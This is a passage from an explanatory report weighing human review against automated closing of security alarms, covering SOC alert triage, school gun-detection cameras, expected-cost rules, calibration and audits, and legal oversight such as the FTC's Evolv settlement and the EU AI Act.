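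In the survey, 18 of the 20 respondents agreed that detecting and first analysing possible attacks requires a human in the loop, and the other two disagreed. Fourteen also thought that analysts could spot unusual network activity that automated systems miss, while one disagreed and five were neutral. The respondents were being asked about their own work, however, and only two reported using tools based on machine learning, so their answers are better evidence about older, rule-based tools than about current AI.

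The "99%" in the paper's title is one lead analyst's estimate of the share of alarms that are false positives. He added that "we still have to look at them". The interviews showed that analysts used "false positive" both for alarms where nothing relevant to security had happened and for benign triggers, which are correct alerts with a legitimate explanation. Customers also called an alarm a false positive if they already knew its cause. Because most of the 99% were benign triggers, the figure does not measure how often the tools malfunctioned.

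Analysts needed to know both their customers and their customers' networks to recognise a benign trigger. One team investigated a large flow of data from a customer to another company, then discovered that the customer had recently bought that company. Another analyst learned to check customers' working hours after activity stopped on a network in a place like Dubai on a Friday, which was not a working day there.

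A third customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. In the database language SQL, "drop table" is also a command that deletes a table of data, and attackers sometimes try to enter such commands in a website's forms. Every sale set off the alarm for this attack. The analysts could not turn the rule off, because the next alert might be a real attack, so they had to know what the shop sold to recognize the false alarms.

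A human judge needs access to context as much as software does, and analysts did not always have it. One security team spent time investigating a surge of unusual traffic caused by a new security tool. Someone had installed the tool without telling the team or the network engineers at the next desks. Some analysts could not see customers' network diagrams because the diagrams were classified, and outside providers saw only the records that the customer had agreed to share.

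The sample was small and not random, since senior contacts had recruited the participants, and most of the centres were in Britain. The researchers also recorded what analysts reported about their judgements but did not measure how often those judgements were right. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) did measure this in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* They showed 12 employees of one security operations centre real alarms from that centre and asked them which indicated true security problems and why. The employees decided correctly in 83% of cases but rarely gave a correct justification.

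That result could mean that analysts have useful knowledge they cannot put into words. Some of them may also have guessed well, or learned which alarms are usually harmless without understanding the particular case. Learning of that kind would help with familiar alarms but much less with a new attack.

### Lack of information, poor judgement and lack of authority

Arguments for a human judge often combine three separate claims: the software lacks the necessary information, it could not weigh that information properly even if it had it, and it should not have the authority to send force against a person.

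An organisation can often fill gaps in its information by connecting more data. A school can link its cameras to the cadets' timetable, and a company can link its badge readers to its personnel records. Software with a list of the customer's subsidiaries could have recognised the traffic to the newly acquired company. Connecting data does not help when nobody has recorded the relevant fact, as with the new security tool. A person can then call people and ask, although software can send questions too. Connecting data can also reduce privacy, particularly if it includes a student's or employee's medical or disciplinary records. The U.S. Secret Service tells threat assessment units to seek records only where they have authorisation and to follow privacy rules.

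Testing can determine whether software can weigh the information, though the answer may change with each generation of AI. A fair test would give the reviewer and the software the same video, timetable and personnel record, and compare their decisions on the same flags. The interviews by Alahmadi and colleagues cannot settle the question, because the tools that the analysts criticised often lacked context that the analysts had. If an analyst with a customer's calendar outperforms a detector without one, the calendar may explain the whole difference.

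The claim about authority would hold however accurate the software became. In the threshold rule for acting on a flag, more accurate software gives a better estimate of P, the probability that the threat is real. It does not determine how much harm armed police do to a student when the alarm is false, or who must answer for that harm, and nobody can discipline a program or question it under oath. Jordan Hill, a co-founder of the security software company HiveWatch, makes a related point in *Human and Tech Collaboration*, published by the security professionals' association ASIS International. He would let software settle routine alarms but reserve ethical judgements and "ultimate accountability" for people.

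US policy on shooting down drones had a similar basis. In 2021, Colonel Marc Pelini, an officer in the military's counter-drone office, said a human had to authorise any attack on a drone. He based this on Defense Department policy, not on any claim that people identify drones more accurately (ASDNews, *DOD Official Discusses Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, 2021). He also knew of discussions about letting AI act with less human involvement against swarms, so faster attacks can lead people to reconsider such a rule.

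The argument from authority applies to sending police or using a weapon, but it gives no reason for a person to look at every clip of a moving branch before software closes it. It is also unclear whether a person must decide on each flag, since people exercise authority when they write rules in advance. Supporters can reply that whoever writes a rule does not know who will be standing in front of the camera. Legal duties of human oversight raise the same question of how close to the event the person must be.

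Accountability also depends on whether the reviewer can give reasons. The Secret Service wants a threat assessment to be "objectively reasonable and articulable". If reviewers resemble the employees in the study by Moosmann and colleagues, many could say what they decided but could not give a correct reason for it. A named person would still be responsible, but the student the police searched would get little explanation.

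Keeping the decision with people can also do harm where no force is involved. When intruders broke into the network of the US retailer Target in 2013, a detection tool flagged their malicious software. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, a security team in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The tool could have deleted the file automatically, but Target's staff had disabled that function. Security centres often do this because experience with false alarms has made them distrust automatic actions that might disrupt the business. This concern is about accuracy, so better software could in principle remove it.

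### Modelling the expert

If experts judge threats well, software might learn to judge as they do. One method, called policy capturing, derives a formula from experts' ratings. Researchers describe many imaginary drones that differ in speed, distance, direction and cargo, and ask experts to rate the threat from each. They then find the weights that best reproduce the ratings:

threat rating = w₁ × speed + w₂ × closeness + w₃ × direction + w₄ × cargo

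Suppose experts rate a drone three points higher if it carries a package and four points higher if it is flying towards a crowd. A formula based on their ratings would then rate a drone that does both seven points above one that does neither. It would apply the same weights every time, which a tired expert might not. The experts would only have to rate drones, not explain their reasoning.

Expert opinion is an attractive basis for drone defence because there are few recorded incidents to learn from, but that shortage also makes the result hard to check. A formula that agrees closely with the experts has captured their policy, including any tendency to overrate the danger of packages.

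Software can also learn which facts experts look for. ContextBuddy, Singh and colleagues' assistant, suggests which information to examine for a new alert, based on the choices in earlier investigations. Expert analysts were hard to recruit, so the researchers trained programs as substitutes. These programs could request groups of data, such as packet counts or contents, before classifying an event. ContextBuddy then learned to imitate their requests.

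In a trial with 13 people who were not security analysts, ContextBuddy's suggestions improved accuracy by 21.1% and reduced the time per alert by 24%. This is evidence that software can learn a useful strategy for choosing context and pass it on to beginners. The trial leaves open whether software can learn the strategies of experienced analysts, because the strategies in this case came from other programs.

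Defenders of human judgement reply that a model covers only the cues its designers gave it. If a drone carrying a package flies low and fast towards a stadium, for example, the model gives it a high threat rating. But the drone may be bringing a defibrillator to a spectator who has collapsed, and an officer who has just heard this on the radio would rate the threat lower. The designers could add medical flights to the model, but only if somebody thought of them first.

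ContextBuddy has the same limitation. Its design assumes that the possible types of context are finite and known in advance. The researchers also removed the source and destination addresses from the data so that the models would not rely on particular addresses. The assistant therefore could not have learned to check who was at the other end of a connection, the information that explained the traffic to the acquired company.

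This reply works only if the human judge can get information the model lacks. The officer with a radio can, and so can an analyst who can call the customer. A reviewer in a distant monitoring centre who sees a cropped image and two buttons may have fewer cues than the model. The ability to recognise an unexpected fact is of little use to a reviewer who never receives it.

### Who holds this view

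School officials such as Rogers defend human verification, as did nearly all the security staff in the survey. Singh and colleagues, who build software that learns to imitate analysts, still describe the human component as "vital" for dealing with uncertainty. They want the software to find relevant evidence and leave the classification to the analyst.

Companies that sell human review, such as ZeroEyes and Omnilert, also support it. Part of what they sell would lose its value if customers came to believe that software could judge threats alone. Companies that sell automation have the opposite incentive. Hill, whose company sells tools that reduce the number of alarms people handle, estimates that software can manage 90% of situations.

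Human review can also protect a vendor when something goes wrong. Omnilert's staff had verified the Kenwood image, but Omnilert told CBS News that the image closely resembled a gun, that the company's involvement ended when the district marked the event as resolved, and that the system had "operated as designed". The district's reviewers cancelled the alert because they saw no weapon. They could correct this recognition error without knowing the student's role, history or intentions.

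## The case for letting software settle most alarms

Human review helps only with the alarms that someone has time to examine. Supporters of automation argue that software should close the many alarms that are almost certainly harmless, so that people can spend their time on the rest. To do this, software must recognise ordinary events reliably, but it does not need to understand unusual ones better than people do.

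### Volume, delay and attention

A security team that receives tens of thousands of alerts a day, like the one at the Illinois supercomputing centre, cannot have a person judge each one.

False alarms also delay the review of real threats. Suppose one flag arrives every minute and a single reviewer, who takes them in order, needs two minutes for each. A flag that arrives four hours into the shift waits another four hours. If software closes 60% of the flags, the reviewer can keep up, and a real threat that the software forwards waits only a few minutes.

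Ranking the queue can also bring real threats forward. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026) tested five ways of ranking alerts on eight datasets. Three tended to put true alerts above false ones: ranking by high severity, by many alerts close together in time and place, and by a variety of alert types close together. However, ranking doesn't shorten the queue, so the alerts at the bottom may still go unread without anyone deciding they are safe to ignore.

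Human attention is also limited. In an article for ASIS International, Jordan Hill of HiveWatch cites Security Industry Association research in which operators missed 45% of screen activity after 20 minutes of continuous monitoring. He does not identify the study. The figure is also weak evidence about reviewers, because watching a wall of screens is a different task from examining a flag.

Software does not get tired, and it can apply the same standard at four in the morning as at noon. This consistency makes its errors easier to correct, because one change to the program fixes every similar case. But until somebody notices an error, the software repeats it in every similar case.

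### Companies and researchers who favour automation

Some of the strongest claims come from companies that sell autonomous monitoring. SecurityInformed (2024) reported that Robotic Assistance Devices (RAD) launched SARA with the claim that it automates the work of people who review footage, assess the situation and decide what to do. *RAD's Agentic AI Platform 'SARA' Streamlines GSOC Operations at OneWatch* (SecurityInfoWatch, 2025) reports that OneWatch, a monitoring company in Indianapolis, adopted SARA because of tired operators, staff shortages and inconsistent service. The company's operators now deal with exceptions instead of watching video continuously.

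RAD claims in a case study that SARA cut OneWatch's false alarms by 85%. OneWatch is an authorised RAD dealer, as SecurityInformed noted, so neither company is neutral. The figure also leaves out missed threats, and a system that closed every alarm would cut false alarms by 100% while dismissing every real threat.

Hill makes a similar commercial claim, that some security teams have cut the time to resolve alarms by more than 90%, but closing a real threat by mistake would also shorten that time. Even the sellers usually keep people involved. *Rethinking alarm monitoring* (ITWeb, 2026), a press release for the security company Argustron, promotes software as never losing focus but describes it as an aid to operators, not a replacement.

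Some security operations researchers hold a similar view. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) argues that security centres lose money through wasted attention rather than missed attacks. Its software escalates only the alerts that pass a strict confidence threshold and archives the rest for optional review by analysts. Another system, AACT, learns from analysts' past actions and closes alerts that look clearly harmless. *CORTEX* (2025) lists it among systems reported to reduce workload usefully while missing few threats.

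Ndichu and colleagues are more cautious, concluding from their survey that the evidence does not yet support fully autonomous decisions in critical security work. Letting software close most alarms is a more modest proposal, because people would still handle the doubtful cases and could check the software's work.

### When to close a flag unseen

Software should close a flag without review if that has a lower expected cost than showing it to a person. As before, C_miss and C_false are the costs of a miss and of a false response. P is now the software's estimate of the probability that the threat behind a particular flag is real.

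Closing the flag does harm only if the threat is real:

cost of closing = P × C_miss

A review can lead to two kinds of error. The reviewer may cancel a real threat or confirm a false one. Let H_r be the share of real threats that the reviewer confirms, F_r the share of false flags that the reviewer confirms, and c the cost of one review. Then:

cost of review = P × (1 − H_r) × C_miss + (1 − P) × F_r × C_false + c

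Closing is cheaper when the first cost is smaller than the second. Rearranging gives the rule:

close the flag when P < (F_r × C_false + c) / (H_r × C_miss + F_r × C_false)

Suppose that a missed threat does 99 units of harm, a false response does 1, and a review does 0.02 by taking up the reviewer's time. The reviewer confirms 95% of real threats and 1% of false flags. Reviewing a harmless flag then does 0.03 units of harm on average, 0.02 from the time spent and 0.01 from the risk of a false response. Reviewing a real threat prevents about 94 units of harm. Software should therefore close any flag with less than about a 0.03% chance (0.03 divided by 94) of being real.

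In the earlier example of one threat in a million scenes, the average flag had a 0.1% chance of being real. A reviewer should see that flag under the original assumptions, but not under every other set of assumptions in this table.

| Assumption | Cut-off for closing | Average flag, at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 0.03% | Review |
| A miss costs ten times as much | 0.003% | Review |
| A review costs ten times as much | 0.22% | Close |
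| The reviewer misses half of real threats | 0.06% | Review |
| The reviewer confirms 30% of false flags | 0.34% | Close |

A shortage of reviewers raises the cut-off because each review delays everything else in the queue. If staff can examine only 100 flags in a shift, an hour spent on weak flags may leave a strong one unread. The cut-off then has to rise until the remaining flags fit into the shift.

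The rule also sends fewer flags to reviewers who often confirm false ones, because their reviews are more likely to end in a needless response. The case for human judgement is stronger when reviewers are more accurate or reviews take fewer resources.

Software can close most flags under this rule only if it sorts them well. Suppose it sorts 1,000 flags, one of them real, into 900 that look weak and 100 that look strong, with a 10% chance that the real threat is among the weak ones. Each weak flag then has about a 0.01% chance of being real. The expected loss is 9.9 units from closing all 900 and about 27.5 from reviewing them, so under the rule the software should close them.

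That policy misses one threat in ten. Many people would find this unacceptable if the threat were a gun in a school, probably because they think such a miss should count as a loss of far more than 99 units. If it counted as 990, the loss would be 99 units from closing the weak flags without review and about 32 from reviewing them, so a person should check them all.

Security teams often limit the share of real threats they miss instead of putting a value on each miss. According to Ndichu and colleagues, the usual design problem is to close as many alerts as possible while keeping the share of real threats closed below a fixed limit, typically 2% in working systems. They also describe the harm from a missed threat as unbounded. If it were, software could never close an alert that had any chance of being real, so a 2% limit implies that the organisation treats that harm as finite.

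Review also has an upper limit on P. With the original numbers, responding at once has a lower expected loss than review when P exceeds about 16%, because the reviewer would wrongly cancel 5% of real threats. If a false response counts as 50 units instead of 1, as it might when armed police are involved, that limit rises to about 91%.

### A simulation in which more review meant more missed attacks

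Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, used a simulation to study how much human review a security centre should have. The simulated centre had three detectors monitoring its network, computers and industrial equipment, and it flagged an event if any detector reacted. Two per cent of events were attacks. Together, the detectors flagged 98.4% of attacks and 14.3% of harmless events.

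Analysts then reviewed a random selection of the flags, and the software acted on the rest. The researchers assumed that an analyst would confirm 90% of real attacks and 5% of false flags.

As the share of flags under review rose from 12% to 100%, the probability that a harmless event led to action fell from 0.126 to 0.007. The probability that the centre detected and acted on an attack also fell, from 0.971 to 0.885. The second result follows directly from the assumption that analysts cancel a tenth of the real attacks they see. If they review every flag, the centre fails to act on a tenth of the attacks that the detectors found. The simulation assumed this rate and did not measure any analyst's accuracy.

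Among 10,000 events, full review would miss about 17 more attacks than 12% review but prevent nearly 1,170 false responses. Leaving aside the analysts' time, full review would do less harm overall unless a missed attack is more than about 70 times as harmful as a false response.

Aljumaily and colleagues conclude that it is best to review some flags but not all. Their equations do not support this if each miss, false response and review has a constant cost. Detection and false alarms both fall linearly as review increases, so total cost is lowest when either no flags or all flags are reviewed. Reviewing only some can be best when software chooses which ones, as it does under the closing rule, instead of picking them at random.

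The simulation also supports automatic action more strongly than automatic closing. If the same centre closed the flags that nobody reviewed, it would detect only about 11% of attacks when analysts reviewed 12% of flags, and 88.5% when they reviewed all of them. Reviewing more flags would then catch more attacks, even with the same imperfect analysts.

The researchers also acknowledge that they invented the detectors' scores, kept the analysts' accuracy constant however many alerts arrived, and assumed that the three detectors made unrelated errors and that automatic responses always worked. A response that failed or that an attacker exploited would strengthen the case for review.

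### Whether the software's probabilities are right

The closing rule depends on the software's estimate of P. The software is calibrated if its probabilities match how often flags are real. For example, about three of every 10,000 flags that it rates at 0.03% should be real. If 30 are real, the true probability is 0.3%, and the software is closing flags that a person should see.

An organisation needs a lot of data to detect that difference, because even a sample of 1,000 closed flags would contain an average of only 0.3 real threats in the first case and three in the second.

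Test results can also mislead, because real threats are often much more common in test data than in everyday use. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested their software on 1,247 alerts, 18% of which came from attacks. About 0.7% of the alerts it closed were attacks, more than 20 times the 0.03% cut-off. If only 0.01% of alerts came from attacks and the software made errors at the same rates, that share would fall to about 0.0003%, well below the cut-off.

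One of supporters' two main replies is that software should close a flag only when it is both confident and consistent. One method runs several models on the same flag and treats disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. Ndichu and colleagues describe a policy of suppressing alerts when confidence is high and escalating them when uncertainty is high.

The second reply is to require more evidence for closing an alert than for escalating it, since closing usually ends the investigation. Tsegai and colleagues built this into their software. One component proposes a decision, another challenges it, and a third applies a stricter standard if the proposal is to close the alert.

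Calibration can also fail over time. In *REFINE*, Chen, Long and Wang (2026) used real data from a large company to test a system that writes its own instructions for closing alerts. The system learned from 100 past alerts for each of four alert types. They accepted a set of instructions only if the software closed none of the past alerts that analysts had escalated, then tried the instructions on 150 later alerts of each type.

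The software again closed no real threats in three of the four alert types. In the fourth, suspicious programs running on a computer, it closed about one real threat in five. In alerts about stolen login credentials, new programs led the software to escalate many harmless alerts that it had not seen before. Its accuracy there fell from 91% to 54%, but it missed no threats. A change in normal activity can therefore cause either missed attacks or only extra work.

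These tests were small, and one later set contained only five real threats. The researchers also treated the analysts' past decisions as the correct answers, so any attack the analysts had missed counted as harmless.

### Attackers who learn what goes unseen

An attacker who learns which flags the software closes can try to make an attack raise the same flags. The software's estimate of P would then be too low, because it is based on a period when harmless events raised those flags. Chen and colleagues did not include such attackers in their tests. Ndichu and colleagues found that studies of working alert filters seldom report the standard defences against these attackers.

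Written exceptions create the same weakness. In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026) studied nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules for detecting attacks on computers. When a rule raises too many false alarms, its maintainers can add an exclusion, which stops the rule from raising an alert in particular circumstances. They found that an intruder without special privileges could satisfy 64% of the exclusions that depended on a file's location or name.

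Attackers can learn what software dismisses, and human review does not remove this risk because they can also learn what people usually dismiss. Organisations can reduce it by closing alarms only on evidence that is hard to fake. For example, a company might trust a record that only its administrators can change, but not a label that any user can choose.

Random checks add some risk for the attacker. If people review a random 1% of closed flags, an attacker whose attempts produce 100 such flags has about a 63% chance of having at least one reviewed. That chance is 1% for an attacker who needs only one attempt and raises one flag, so the checks protect much less against a single quick attack.

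### Random audits of closed flags

When software closes a flag that nobody reviews, nobody learns whether the software was right. If analysts then retrain it only on the flags it passed to them, it gets no information about the threats it missed. *STRAL* (2026), a study of how alert filters adapt, warns that selectively sampled feedback may not represent the full stream of alerts. Checking only the closed flags nearest the cut-off would create the same problem, because it would not reveal threats among the flags that scored far from it.

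A random audit avoids this by giving every closed flag some chance of review. In Chen and colleagues' design, the system writes new instructions from recent alerts if a sampled check finds even one threat that the software should have escalated, or if the system's accuracy drops noticeably. A drop in accuracy may reveal a problem before anyone finds a missed threat.

Retraining can introduce new errors while correcting old ones, so *STRAL* counts the detections lost after an update as well as those gained. One version of its system tests each update on previously labelled alerts before using it.

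If reviewers audit n random closed flags and find no real threats, they can be 95% confident that real threats make up less than about 3/n of all closed flags. They would need to check about 10,000 flags to support a cut-off of 0.03%. At 0.02 units each, those reviews would total 200 units, about the same as two misses.

Even a careful audit can be slow to find a problem. Suppose software closes 20,000 flags a day, 0.1% of them are real threats, and reviewers check 1% at random. The reviewers would see a real threat about once every five days, and in that time the software would have closed about 100 of them. This audit measures how often the software fails, but it catches very few of the threats it missed.

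Without a regular audit, mistaken decisions can last for years. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran found that exclusions were added to the SigmaHQ rules 1,642 times and withdrawn only 304 times. They estimated that about 87% of exclusions were still in force after three years. Exclusions lasted just as long on rules that were the collection's only defence against a type of attack. People made these decisions, so the study is evidence of how rarely organisations revisit their exclusions, but it doesn't measure how well AI closes alerts.

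An office with a small alarm system could not complete the audit in a reasonable time. At 14 flags a day, the rough estimate for Baltimore County's gun-detection program, it would need about two years to collect 10,000 flags, even if the software closed all of them. Its staff can examine every flag, so it also has little reason to let the software close any unseen. A security centre with tens of thousands of daily alerts has a much stronger reason to automate and can test the results within weeks.

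## The case that human review gives false assurance

An office with time to examine every flag may still do it badly. Critics of human review think this happens often, and that the promise of a human check makes alarm systems look safer than they are.

Critics argue that most reviewers will tend to agree with the software because they see only what it has selected, often with a box around the suspicious object, and have seconds to decide. Yet when someone asks whether the detector is good enough, officials can point to the reviewer, so a school or police force may install a detector that it would otherwise have rejected. When the system makes a mistake, the reviewer gets the blame, despite having chosen neither the detector nor the time allowed for each decision. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economics institute in Germany, complains in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight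 needs* that too many people treat human oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about the AI.

A ZeroEyes alert about a clarinet sent police to a Florida school. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union, who has studied school security systems, said afterward in The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025) that when software flags a gun and seconds may matter, the reviewer "is going to err on the side of saying it's a weapon".

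ZeroEyes' co-founder, Sam Alaimo, partly agrees, but he regards this as good practice. He told the newspaper that school and police leaders want the alert if the reviewer has even "a fraction of a doubt". That instruction is right under the threshold rule for acting on a flag if missing a gun is far worse than a false response, but it also makes each confirmation weaker evidence. In the earlier example, confirmation by a reviewer who confirmed 30% of false flags raised the odds of a real threat only about threefold. An officer who hears that a trained person has verified a gun may assume a much larger increase, even if the reviewer followed instructions.

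### Green's argument against relying on oversight

Ben Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals on human oversight of government algorithms. He uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment when an algorithm makes a particular prediction or decision, such as a judge deciding whether to follow a risk score's recommendation to release a defendant before trial. A reviewer who confirms or cancels a flag has a similar role.

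The documents take three approaches, and he objects to each.

| Approach | Documents | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions that software makes "solely" by itself | 20 | A reviewer who approves everything is enough to avoid the restriction |
| Emphasise human discretion | 14 | People often follow bad advice and override good advice |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | No document defines the term, and the suggested ingredients either don't improve decisions or are very hard to achieve |

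Much of the evidence comes from policing and the courts. Police in London judged the matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct about three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States made the opposite mistake, frequently overriding recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates. Green therefore claims that people are bad at knowing when to defer to machines, not that they always defer.

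He also reports some contrary evidence. Algorithmic advice can make people's predictions more accurate, and child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's errors.

Green's second objection is that oversight policies make poor algorithms acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular. Judges have no reason to use a score that never changes a sentence. If the score does change sentences, the court should have asked whether it was accurate and fair enough to do so, instead of relying on judges to correct it.

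The same objection applies to a school that requires human review because its detector is wrong too often to call the police by itself. The school needs evidence that its reviewers correct those errors.

The evidence about poor judgement transfers less easily to alarms. A judge cannot check a risk score's prediction of what a defendant will do, but a reviewer can look at the supposed gun. Governments also often adopt prediction algorithms because they outperform staff, and then ask the same staff to correct them, whereas schools buy gun detection because nobody can watch 7,000 cameras. A person may well be better than software at judging a single picture. In Baltimore County, fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts that reached the district's staff required the police, which suggests that the staff did not simply confirm whatever they received.

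### How blame reaches the nearest operator

A wrongful arrest in Detroit shows how organisations can use the human check to defend themselves after a failure. Green recounts that police arrested a Black man solely because of a clearly wrong facial recognition match. All three companies behind the system blamed the people who had used it. So did the police chief, who said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Officers who arrest someone on such weak evidence deserve some blame, but Green holds the chief and the companies, who had chosen to give officers that evidence, more responsible.

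Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when the system fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have helped cool the reactor, and early news coverage concentrated on human error. But the control room did not display the water level directly, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also known for weeks about the blocked pipe that started the accident and had kept the reactor running.

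Another example is the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed 228 people. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and they stalled the plane. Elish points out that the certification rules count an autopilot as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the handover causes an accident, the failure can therefore only be the pilot's.

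An alarm company can make the same argument. If a product is designed to flag anything that resembles a gun and let a person check it, a false flag is part of normal operation. Omnilert's statement that its system had "operated as designed" at Kenwood High School is consistent with that reasoning.

Elish does not think operators always take the blame. In the mid-1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians had no way to see the fault, and investigators had spent months identifying it before the public heard about the accidents. People are more likely to blame an operator in the first days after a well-publicised event, when they know who was at the controls but not how the system worked.

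Her cases show that this can happen, but they are a handful of famous accidents and can't be used to estimate how often it does. They also concern public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, rather than legal liability. Even so, they complicate the argument that a person should decide so that someone can be held responsible. Holding a reviewer responsible is fair only if the reviewer had enough information, time and authority to decide differently.

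### What critics would do instead

Hannah Quay-de la Vallee, a computer scientist at the Center for Democracy and Technology, sees "a real mismatch" between what people expect of weapon detection and what it can do. Her examples in Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* are the shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville and a 2022 stabbing at a school in Utica, New York, where a student had carried a hunting knife through Evolv's scanners. In both cases the software missed the weapon. Parents who hear that a trained person verifies every detection may not realise that this check can't catch a weapon the software has missed.

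One remedy is to make organisations publish evidence of how well a system works, including its error rates. Green would require a government agency to publish a written case for an algorithm and obtain public approval before using it. The agency would have to show that the algorithm is accurate and that people can oversee it. Researchers would test how well people and the algorithm work together, first with members of the public in a laboratory and then with the professionals who would use it. The agency would keep monitoring the results afterwards. For a gun detector, useful figures would include precision before and after human review, and the share of planted test weapons that the whole system finds.

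A further remedy is to limit what an alarm may trigger. Green would ban some uses outright, including facial recognition by police. For other uses, the role of software would depend on how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Reliable software could largely handle routine decisions, but people alone should make decisions that need a lot of discretion if the algorithm is untrustworthy. In mixed cases, people should decide by default, and an algorithm should assist only if tests show that it improves their decisions.

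A milder limit would keep the alarm but restrict the response. If only 4% of facial recognition matches are correct, as the Detroit chief's figure implies, a match may justify checking where someone was on the day of the crime, but not arresting them. A school could likewise send a staff member to look into an unconfirmed flag, but call armed police only after a second source confirms it. This would prevent some dangerous responses to false alarms, but it would delay the police when the gun is real.

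Quay-de la Vallee also suggests investing in students' well-being. Simone Browne, who studies surveillance at the University of Texas at Austin, mentions mental health counselling and training in defusing violence. The attacker at Antioch High School had recently been suspended for threatening another student with a box cutter, which gave staff a warning that no camera could have given them. But critics of the school's security told Undark that ordinary metal detectors would probably have found his gun. Counselling programmes should meet the same standard of evidence as detectors, and these remarks do not show how many attacks either would prevent for the same money.

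### The FTC's settlement with Evolv

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treated the gap between expectations and performance as false advertising. In November 2024 it accused Evolv of claiming that its scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless belongings. The FTC said the company also claimed that the scanners were faster and more accurate than metal detectors and would cut labour costs by 70%.

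The Utica stabbing was part of the complaint. After the scanners missed the seven-inch knife, school officials raised the scanners' sensitivity, and the false-alarm rate rose to 50%. In 2023 Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting to find more knives, but it warned customers that the scanners would still miss some, would raise more false alarms and might need extra staff. The supposed labour saving therefore depended on using a less sensitive setting, which missed more knives.

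The court's order took effect in December 2024. Under its terms, set out in the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), Evolv may not make claims about detection, false alarms, labour costs or other aspects of performance without reliable evidence, such as objective tests by qualified people using methods their profession accepts.

Evolv also had to let some schools cancel contracts they had signed between April 2022 and June 2023. They had 60 days to cancel after receiving a notice. The order excluded schools that had first run a trial of at least 30 days, bought 15 or more scanners, or added scanners more than 45 days after they began using them, presumably because such customers had seen how the scanners performed. Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and the order imposed no fine.

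The FTC's five commissioners voted unanimously to file the case, but Melissa Holyoak (2024) opposed the order's right to cancel. Andrew Ferguson supported it but thought it put the agency "on the very edge of its authority".

The settlement gives critics only part of what they want. It requires Evolv to have evidence for its claims, but not to publish its error rates or reach a minimum accuracy. It also sets no standards for the staff who search students after an alert.

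### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

European law goes further by regulating oversight itself. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as amended up to July 2026. Providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them during use. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
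- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

Under an additional rule, nobody may act on a system's remote identification of a person by face or other biometric data until at least two competent, trained people with the necessary authority have separately confirmed it. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. An arrest like the one in Detroit could therefore be exempt.

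EENA's *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services* explains that the Act treats systems as high-risk if they evaluate and classify emergency calls, dispatch police, firefighters or medical aid, or decide who gets help first. The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. RAYVN's *Emergency Dispatch AI Is High-Risk Under the EU AI Act*, an article by a software vendor, reports that the EU has postponed them to December 2027.

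A system stays on this list even if a human makes the final decision. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives the example of software that identifies life-threatening calls in a queue and alerts a call-taker, who decides what to do. The software is still high-risk because it classifies the calls, whereas software that only transcribes them is not. This rule avoids the weakness Green found in rules against "solely" automated decisions, which is that an organisation could escape them by adding a token reviewer.

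Gun-detection cameras are harder to classify. They do not evaluate calls, but a system that sends its alerts directly to the police might count as dispatching them. The European Commission's examples include a wildfire system that can send firefighters without a call. A camera system that alerts only a school's own reviewers is less like that example.

The Act still largely assumes that reviewers are competent, which critics dispute. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the machine's output, so making reviewers aware of it is unlikely to be enough. The power to override also helps little if reviewers cannot tell when to use it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, add that the causes of the bias do not match how the Act divides responsibility between companies that provide AI systems and organisations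 that use them. For example, an alarm company may design a clear screen, but a monitoring centre can undo the benefit by giving its staff five seconds to review each flag.

The word "effectively" could make the oversight duty much stronger. If regulators interpret it as requiring proof that reviewers catch errors, providers will have to test people and software together, as Green proposes. Article 14 sets no minimum accuracy or decision time for reviewers and no limit on their workload. It does treat oversight as a defence against risks that remain after other safeguards, and it holds providers partly responsible for making oversight possible. This shared responsibility partly answers Elish's concern, because it would give investigators a legal reason to examine the system's design as well as the operator's conduct.

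### When a weak check is better than none

Defenders of human review can reply that even a poor reviewer stops some false alarms. In the example of one threat in a million scenes, responding to every flag did about 1,001 units of harm. A reviewer who confirmed 30% of false flags reduced that to about 306, so removing the reviewer and keeping the detector would more than triple the harm.

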